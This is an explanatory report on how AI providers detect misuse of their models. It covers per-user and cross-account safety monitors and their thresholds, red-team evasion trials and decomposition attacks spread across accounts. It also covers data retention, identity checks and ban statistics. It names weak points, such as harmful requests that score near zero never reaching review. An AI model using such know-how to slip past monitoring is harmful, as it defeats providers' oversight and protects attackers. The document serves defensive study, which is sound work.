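The monitor's small safety classifier, trained on examples of both kinds of request, scores every request separately. For each user, the monitor keeps the highest-scoring requests, up to 30, however old they are. A language model then reads this list, starting with the most suspicious request, and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the monitor blocks the user's further requests.

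Each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 requests. With the larger language model, Llama-3-70B, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the small classifier in both stages, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The gain therefore depended heavily on using a model that could interpret 30 requests together.

The paper also reports precision, which seems to improve much more. When one request in 100 was harmful and the threshold gave 90% recall, precision was 1.5% for single requests and 13% for users. When one request in 4,000 was harmful, precision was close to zero for single requests and 17.4% for users.

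These precision figures are hard to interpret because they compare the share of harmful requests with the share of harmful users, and the paper does not make clear how common harmful users were. The result at one in 4,000 is especially doubtful. If users sent at most 400 requests, as in the main experiment, more than nine in ten harmful users would have sent no harmful request, so a monitor could reach 90% recall only by flagging many people without evidence against them.

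The paper gives no usable false positive rate either. The figures it labels as false positive rates all equal one minus the precision, so they are the share of flags that were wrong. For example, when one request in 100 was harmful, 87% of the flags on users were wrong. The AUROC figures are better evidence that the list helps.

The list only requires the monitor to store a few requests per user and make one extra call to a model. But the provider must know which requests come from the same user. Brown and colleagues argue that running several accounts costs money and may itself leave traces. They also suggest that stronger identity checks would make these monitors more useful.

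*Magnet* describes a monitor that records what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests looked. Experts first list the components of each harmful product. After each session, the monitor ticks off any components that the model supplied, and it never removes a tick. It flags the user once a set share of one list is ticked, such as five components out of eight.

A human reviewer can check such a result more easily than a score. However, the experts have to think of each harmful product in advance, and an honest professional may need many of the same components. The method would also do little against the seller of restaurant reviews, because the list would have only one item, a review, and the diner's request would match it too.

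### How the cross-account monitor works

None of these monitors can connect requests from separate accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor designed to connect such requests as they arrive.

A real espionage campaign motivated Brown and colleagues' work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations by giving it tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and, according to Brown and colleagues, identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions.

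Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the current conversation and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. This monitor is a language model that sees nothing from other conversations.
2. As in Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across conversations, another program turns the text into a list of numbers, or vector, that reflects its meaning.
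3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one, whose centre moves slightly towards it.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and in order of their scores.
5. If the cluster has gathered enough weak evidence, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious stored conversations. It then decides whether to allow or refuse the request. The same review takes place if the new request has a high score of its own.

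The third step measures closeness with a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Suppose a request has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and two clusters have centres at (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), though real vectors have many more entries. The dot products are 0.96 and 0.80. If the minimum for joining a cluster is 0.9, the request joins the first one.

In the fifth step, the monitor sends a cluster to the language model for review if its highest scores add up to a large enough total and enough of its conversations reach a minimum score. Suppose it requires a total of at least 1.2 and three conversations with scores of at least 0.3. Three conversations from different accounts with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 total 1.3, so the language model reviews them together, even though none of them would look very suspicious alone. The researchers set the real thresholds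 by testing them on separate data.

Adding scores is a rough substitute for multiplying likelihood ratios. Both methods have the same weakness when the signals are not independent, since a harmless phrase that raises one score may raise many others in the cluster. The final review is partly a safeguard against this. Its instructions tell the language model to treat suspicious activity in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

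Clusters also make the monitor fast enough to use before the model replies. Clio groups a sample of past conversations all at once, which would take too long to repeat for each request. With a million past conversations in 5,000 clusters, the cross-account monitor would make 5,000 comparisons for a new request instead of a million. In the experiments, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because very few needed the final review.

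The design still depends on at least some individual requests looking slightly suspicious. Fifty requests for restaurant reviews from fifty accounts would probably land in one cluster, but the language model would never examine them if the standard monitor gave each one a score close to zero. A version that detects fake reviews would need other signals, such as a sudden rise in reviews for one restaurant.

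### What the cross-account monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated attack campaigns that used tasks from cybersecurity competitions. They inserted the hostile conversations at random points in a much larger stream of benign ones, most of which came from AI agents doing programming or web tasks. They repeated the test five times with new benign conversations. The standard monitor used the same language model and safety instructions, so the comparison mainly shows what evidence from other accounts added.

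| Benign conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, at the same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Recall here is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. A campaign may involve many requests, so it can count as caught even if the monitor didn't stop it. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

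The cross-account monitor did better in every comparison and tended to detect campaigns sooner. In the more sensitive setting, on a measure of the slowest cases, 25.4 harmful steps passed before detection, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught fewer campaigns. This could matter as much as the higher recall, because an attacker who gets a third fewer steps may never reach the most damaging part of an attack.

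Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities, and the researchers used the results to improve the design. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, longer histories helped only at first. This is good evidence that the gain came from combining sessions, not just from giving the monitor more text. The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to trick the model into answering openly harmful requests, because they reused similar wording under different identities.

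### Why rarer misuse is harder

One test stream mixed the 272 hostile conversations with 27,200 benign ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% means wrongful refusals in about 400 benign conversations, more than the total number of hostile ones. Even if the monitor had flagged all 272 hostile conversations, they would have made up only about 40% of the flagged conversations.

Misuse on a real service is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. At one in 10,000, the same false positive rate would produce about 147 wrongful refusals for every hostile conversation. To keep the experiment's ratio, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.015%. For comparison, Anthropic's two-stage classifier for weapons questions flagged 0.05% of real traffic for refusal, and weapons questions are usually easier to recognise.

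More benign traffic also adds false evidence to the clusters. Suppose the standard monitor mistakenly gives one harmless request in 10,000 a score of 0.5. A cluster with 1,000 harmless requests will usually contain none of these mistakes, but one with 100,000 will contain about ten, enough to trigger a review in the example above. The provider could raise the threshold or discard old evidence sooner, but either change would also make slow campaigns harder to catch.

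Brown and colleagues say that the monitor's advantage shrinks as benign traffic grows very large, but the table doesn't show this clearly. The gap in recall was 6 to 12 percentage points with ten benign conversations per hostile one, and about 11 points with a hundred. The false positive rates differ between the two settings, so the gaps are not directly comparable. The researchers also did not test anything close to one hostile conversation in 10,000.

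A provider could send the flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of refusing requests automatically. Honest users could then keep working during the review, but so could attackers. Waiting for a reviewer could defeat the purpose of real-time monitoring if a cyberattack takes only hours, though a delay of a day or two would do little harm with a fake-review business that runs for months.

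The other difficulty is knowing which accounts belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that such monitoring cannot both protect well and leave honest users largely undisturbed when the provider cannot link an attacker's accounts. Similar content is weak evidence that accounts belong together, since thousands of programmers may ask about the same error in the same week. The shared payment methods and synchronised timing that Anthropic found in the distillation campaigns are much stronger evidence, but the cross-account monitor uses neither.

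### What simulated traffic can show about real services

Simulated traffic is good for comparing monitors because researchers can run two designs on the same stream, change the share of hostile conversations and count every miss. The finding that evidence from other conversations helps detect misuse is therefore fairly solid, at least for attacks like the simulated ones.

The false positive rates are much less certain. Agents fixing bugs in standard programming tests are easier to tell from attackers than security professionals are. Brown and colleagues also counted every exercise from a cybersecurity competition as forbidden. Students and professionals do these exercises for practice, so on a real service, honest people would send some of the same requests that counted as hostile in the test. Brown and colleagues don't argue that a provider should refuse such exercises, and they warn the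 reviewing model in its instructions that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

Results can also vary greatly between sets of benign conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that looks at one session at a time. With a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on the researchers' own validation data, it flagged only about 18 of 3,217 benign coding sessions (0.56%) from an outside dataset. The false-positive rate fell in this case, but it could rise on a service with more security researchers among its customers.

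Conversations written by a language model may also contain clues that real traffic would lack. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, Gemma 4 was given the goal of each conversation when it made up the tools' results, so it may have left small differences between harmful and harmless conversations that a monitor can pick up. The researchers tested for the clues they could think of and acknowledge that others may remain. *Magnet* reduces this problem for benign traffic by including real ChatGPT conversations. But if only the hostile conversations are artificial, a monitor might learn to recognise artificial writing instead of misuse.

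The recall figures could be too high or too low. Real attackers may behave in ways that the researchers did not imagine, which would lower recall. They may also be more careless than simulated ones, which would raise it. The operators in OpenAI's reports asked ChatGPT to edit performance reviews and status updates about their own campaigns, whereas the simulated attackers had no superiors to report to. A monitor that also checked such documents, or compared payment details, might catch campaigns that the experiments would count as missed.

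A provider could measure the false positive rate by running a cross-account monitor on live traffic without blocking any requests, as Anthropic did for a month with its weapons classifier. Reviewers would then examine a random sample of the flagged conversations to see how many came from honest users. The provider could also estimate recall by planting test campaigns in the same traffic, but the estimate would again depend on how closely they resembled real ones.

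## Enforcing usage policies on API customers

The monitors in these experiments need a store of past requests and a way to tell users apart. An API provider may have neither, because users' requests often reach it through other companies.

### From the person to the model

Suppose the seller of restaurant reviews uses a marketing app made by a small software company. She types the restaurant's name into a form. The app adds its own instructions and sends the request to Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offers models from many developers.

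The software company deals with the seller most directly. It probably has her email address and payment details, it can keep a copy of every review, and it can close her account without affecting anyone else. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises developers to store an ID with each request, consider requiring users to sign up, and warn, throttle or suspend those who repeatedly break the rules. But a small company may have nobody whose job is to look for abuse, and it would lose a paying customer by closing her account.

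AWS knows the software company but not the seller. It processes the text on its servers, keeps it for up to 30 days for this model, and may have staff review it. AWS can suspend the software company's access, but this would cut off every honest user of the app along with the seller.

Anthropic made the model and wrote the usage policy the seller is breaking, but it doesn't receive her name or her text. It exerts influence mainly through the conditions it sets for AWS, such as human review.

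In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system that stored no requests or replies and shared at most anonymised classifier statistics with model developers. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to send their requests and replies to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had given up its neutrality and become a "passthrough". AWS's *Data retention* now classes the setting for sharing data with Anthropic as legacy, and AWS reviews requests and replies itself.

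Which company processes a customer's data depends on the cloud service. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for one of two versions on Google Cloud. Google is the processor for the other version, and Amazon is the processor for Bedrock. A customer that uses Claude through both Anthropic and Bedrock therefore leaves part of its history with each company, and neither can see the whole pattern unless they compare records.

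### One API key for thousands of people

An API key is a secret code that identifies the customer's account on each request. Suppose the marketing app has 20,000 honest users, and all their requests carry the same key. If each user asks for one review a month, a monitor that counts reviews per key would wrongly flag the software company as a review mill. If the seller then orders 1,000 fake reviews a month, they make up less than 5% of the reviews on the key, and 1,000 new honest users would cause the same increase.

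Counting flags can also make an app with many honest users look worse than a lone misuser. If an app's 20,000 honest users each send ten requests a month and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of those requests, the app gets about 200 wrong flags a month. A lone misuser with a separate account might get only a handful.

Safety identifiers, which distinguish a developer's users from one another, solve much of this. Developers create each identifier by scrambling an email address or internal user number so that the original isn't revealed. OpenAI could then see that the seller had generated 1,000 reviews while everybody else had generated one each, and could block her without learning her name. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and Anthropic leaves the choice to developers.

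Sending an identifier for each user helps protect honest developers from blocks caused by other people's misuse. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards developers' requests to many model providers, warns that requests without an identifier share one account-level identity at the provider, so a block triggered by one user can affect the developer's whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes the same kind of protection.

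But the provider has to trust the developer's records, because it usually can't check that each code stands for one real person. Two apps may well have different codes for the same person. A developer who profits from misuse also has little reason to supply accurate codes. Mistaken blocks are hard to reverse, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code.

### What each provider keeps

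The table below compares current rules for text. It is based mainly on documentation from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The Azure column covers the models that Microsoft runs itself, including OpenAI's. Microsoft's page on data handling doesn't list a number of days, so that figure comes from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer.

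| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the provider logs | Requests, replies and classifier results | Requests, replies and classifier results | Samples of requests and replies, after signs of abuse | All traffic for Claude Fable models, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, nothing for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| For how long | Up to 30 days, or longer if law or safety requires it | Usually up to 30 days; flagged text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Up to 30 days (2025 figure) | Up to 30 days |
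| Whether people review it | Possible, unless the customer is exempt | Possible, for example after a flag | Possible, if automated review is not confident enough | Possible for Claude Fable models, by AWS staff |
| Which customers may be exempt | Those OpenAI approves | Those Anthropic approves, with extra conditions for Fable models | Approved customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme | Eligible customers, model by model |
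| Identifier for each end user | Recommended | Optional | Optional | Not mentioned in the abuse-detection rules |

A thirty-day retention period is long enough to connect requests made two weeks apart, such as the refused plan and the status report in the campaign against Takaichi, but too short to reveal slow accumulation over several years, as in some of the Rytr accounts. Anthropic's longer period for flagged text doesn't help with requests that are never flagged.

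Azure's monitoring combines evidence across requests, but much of that evidence comes from content classifiers. The signals Microsoft lists include how often the classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is, and whether repeated behaviour suggests intent. A customer who requests thousands of pleasant restaurant reviews might score close to zero on frequency and severity.

### What zero data retention removes

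Under zero data retention, the provider checks each request as it arrives and then discards the text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. Discarding the text doesn't affect classifiers that check single requests, but it prevents monitors from reviewing a user's history. Clio excludes these customers.

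Some evidence remains even when a customer has zero data retention. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results for these customers, and any provider that charges by use has to measure how much each account uses. A provider could notice that an account's traffic had suddenly multiplied, or add up many slightly raised classifier scores. But fake reviews would probably score low, and without the text nobody at the provider could check what the extra traffic contained.

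Providers reduce the risk by approving each customer first. A bank that has signed a contract is much less likely to sell fake reviews than a new account with no history. But an approved customer may run an app with thousands of users. OpenAI makes such customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so the customers have to do monitoring that OpenAI can't.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that customers in finance, healthcare and law objected that they could not use the models on those terms, and that Microsoft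 restricted internal use of the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each since announced a system that analyses past requests without letting their own staff read them. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, automatically checks content kept either in storage the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also lets the customer hold the data, but sends its alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must provide staff to review those alerts.

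According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic's system is ready. The current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for this exception on Bedrock.

Anthropic's design suits a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen its login details. It is much less useful if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the alert goes to that customer. OpenAI can at least act on the signal it receives, but an investigator who knows only a category and a severity cannot search X or a review site for the text, a step OpenAI took with many influence operations.

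Both systems also focus on misuse more dangerous than fake reviews. Anthropic gives cyberattacks, biological capabilities and stolen credentials as examples of what it will monitor for.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do less damage. As a simple rule, a response is worthwhile if the probability of misuse is higher than this threshold:

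threshold = cost of a wrong response ÷ (cost of a wrong response + benefit of a correct one)

Suppose that stopping a review mill prevents 20 units of harm, and that an email asking a customer to explain its traffic would stop a dishonest customer but cause an honest one 1 unit of harm. The email is then justified when the probability of misuse is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A ban that causes an honest business 400 units of harm is justified only above about 95%. The account in the earlier example, where fifty weak signals gave a 48% probability of misuse, would justify the email but not the ban. A single flag with a precision of 0.9% would justify neither.

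Refusing a single request is usually the mildest response. It requires a clear violation in the text but no user history, and an honest user who is refused by mistake loses only one answer. When a request looks harmless, however, refusing it to someone who would misuse the answer means refusing it to honest users too. OpenAI sometimes delays a reply to run more checks, which makes an honest user wait a little longer.

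A provider can impose a rate limit because a customer's volume is unusual, without evidence of bad intent. Rate limits work especially well against harm that comes from the total number of messages. With a limit of 100 messages a day, sending the forty thousand enquiries to a government office would take more than a year. But the same limit would make an honest app with thousands of users unusable, so the provider needs identifiers for individual users or higher limits for customers with a good explanation for their volume.

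Providers should normally warn a customer after repeated flags rather than a single one. Microsoft emails a customer after its review confirms that abuse has reached a threshold. It usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

A provider can ask a customer for information while the evidence is still ambiguous. AWS may do this when its automated checks find a potential violation, and may suspend customers who don't reply. Asking helps because an honest marketing agency can show the interviews behind its testimonials, while a review mill has none. Failure to reply is weaker evidence of misuse, since AWS sends these requests to the account's email address, which may be out of date.

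An identity check is more intrusive. Anthropic was introducing such checks for "a few use cases" in April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Shared payment details or synchronised requests across accounts could justify checking particular customers. A check helps link accounts and makes it harder for banned customers to return, but it provides little evidence of what customers intend to do, since someone with a valid passport can still sell fake reviews.

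Some providers restrict sensitive capabilities to approved customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, but only approved partners can use Mythos, and Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Microsoft also limits access to some models. Applicants to these programmes have to give the provider good reason to grant access, so the provider can refuse them without having evidence against them.

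A ban requires strong evidence. OpenAI completely blocks an end user's identifier only for a "high confidence" violation. When the requests look harmless, that confidence usually has to come from other evidence, such as matching posts on fake accounts or a performance review of a propaganda campaign. Banning a developer also cuts off everyone else who uses the app, so it should require stronger evidence than banning one end user, unless the developer is clearly running the misuse.

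Providers can also share indicators, such as email addresses or payment details connected with misuse. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it bans accounts and, "where appropriate", shares insights with partners. Sharing needs the strongest evidence of all if other companies will act on it automatically, because a mistake could shut an honest customer out of several services. The receiving company should treat an indicator as a reason to investigate. Otherwise it may ban an account solely because of the indicator, and the first company may count that ban as independent confirmation.

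### What the ban figures leave out

Anthropic publishes the numbers of its bans, appeals and reversals every six months. In the table, the figures for 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), those for early 2025 from a later Anthropic update, and those for 2026 from Anthropic (2026). No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, quotes Anthropic's figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
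| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last period, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

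The share of bans that were wrong could be much lower or higher than the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded. In the first half of 2026, the 42,000 reversals amounted to 0.4% of all bans. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong at the same rate as appeals succeeded, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. Neither figure is reliable, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, but some honest users give up, and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

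The totals cover all of Anthropic's products, so they don't show how many API customers lost access. They also combine usage policy violations with breaches of other terms and of the rules on supported countries. They count accounts rather than people, so a single network with thousands of accounts can change the total noticeably.

Even perfect figures on wrongful bans would not be enough to calculate recall or the false positive rate, which also depends on the number of legitimate accounts. Anthropic could measure the accuracy of its bans much better if independent reviewers examined a random sample of them. With a sample of 1,000 bans and an error rate of 5%, the estimate would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate.

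Appeals can also fail when a technical error caused the deactivation. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user had read that a bug was causing deactivations and that appeals were failing without explanation. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked users who were still affected to contact support.

### Legal duties

Providers mention fairly narrow legal duties in these documents. OpenAI says the law requires it and other providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention.

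The EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to report on how they moderate content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video tool Sora, but not the API. Anthropic's reports cover certain features of Claude.ai. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. This duty gives them a reason to monitor for severe misuse, but the article does not specify identity checks for API customers.

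None of these is a general duty to identify every API customer or search requests for fake reviews. Other laws may impose duties in particular cases, and Anthropic cites "legal obligations" as one reason for its identity checks. American companies also have an indirect reason to check their records, because they can be liable for a customer's deception under the "reason to know" standard that the FTC restated in the Rytr case.

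### The argument over monitoring customers

Supporters of closer monitoring argue that a provider can't enforce a policy on people it knows nothing about. On its page about identity checks, Anthropic says that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". The distillation campaigns support this view, because Anthropic relied partly on payment methods to link the accounts. Leaving enforcement to developers is also risky, because some of them profit from the misuse.

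The main objection is confidentiality. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports. Promising careful review doesn't help a customer who has no right to show reviewers the documents. Storing the data under the customer's control and checking it automatically is a good solution in many of these cases, although Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

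That answer is mostly available to large organisations. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including many large banks, and Microsoft considers exemptions only for customers with an account team or in an eligible programme. A lawyer working alone may have equally sensitive files but no account team. Providers would protect confidentiality more fairly if they based exemptions on the sensitivity of the material as well as the customer's size.

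Other critics want people to be able to use these models anonymously. A Chinese dissident whom the police are already harassing has good reason not to send a passport to a technology company, which could suffer a data breach. Scrambled user identifiers let a provider count one person's requests without knowing who the person is. But they don't help the provider link several accounts to the same person, which may be impossible without payment records or an identity check.

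Monitoring more customers also creates more opportunities for wrongful bans. No AI Lockout calls for every appeal to get a real review and a real reason. A chance to explain before losing access may be even more valuable to a business that depends on an API. Advance notice can give a misuser time to continue, but this is a much stronger reason to act immediately against a cyberattack than against a suspected review mill.

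Finally, misusers can move to models they download and run themselves, where no provider checks their requests. This objection is strongest for the misuse that is hardest to detect. A fake 80-word restaurant review doesn't require a leading model, so identity checks for all writing tasks would burden millions of honest users and might stop few sellers of fake reviews. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks that only the most capable models can carry out. Even misusers who say they run their own models don't always rely on them, as the campaign against Takaichi showed.
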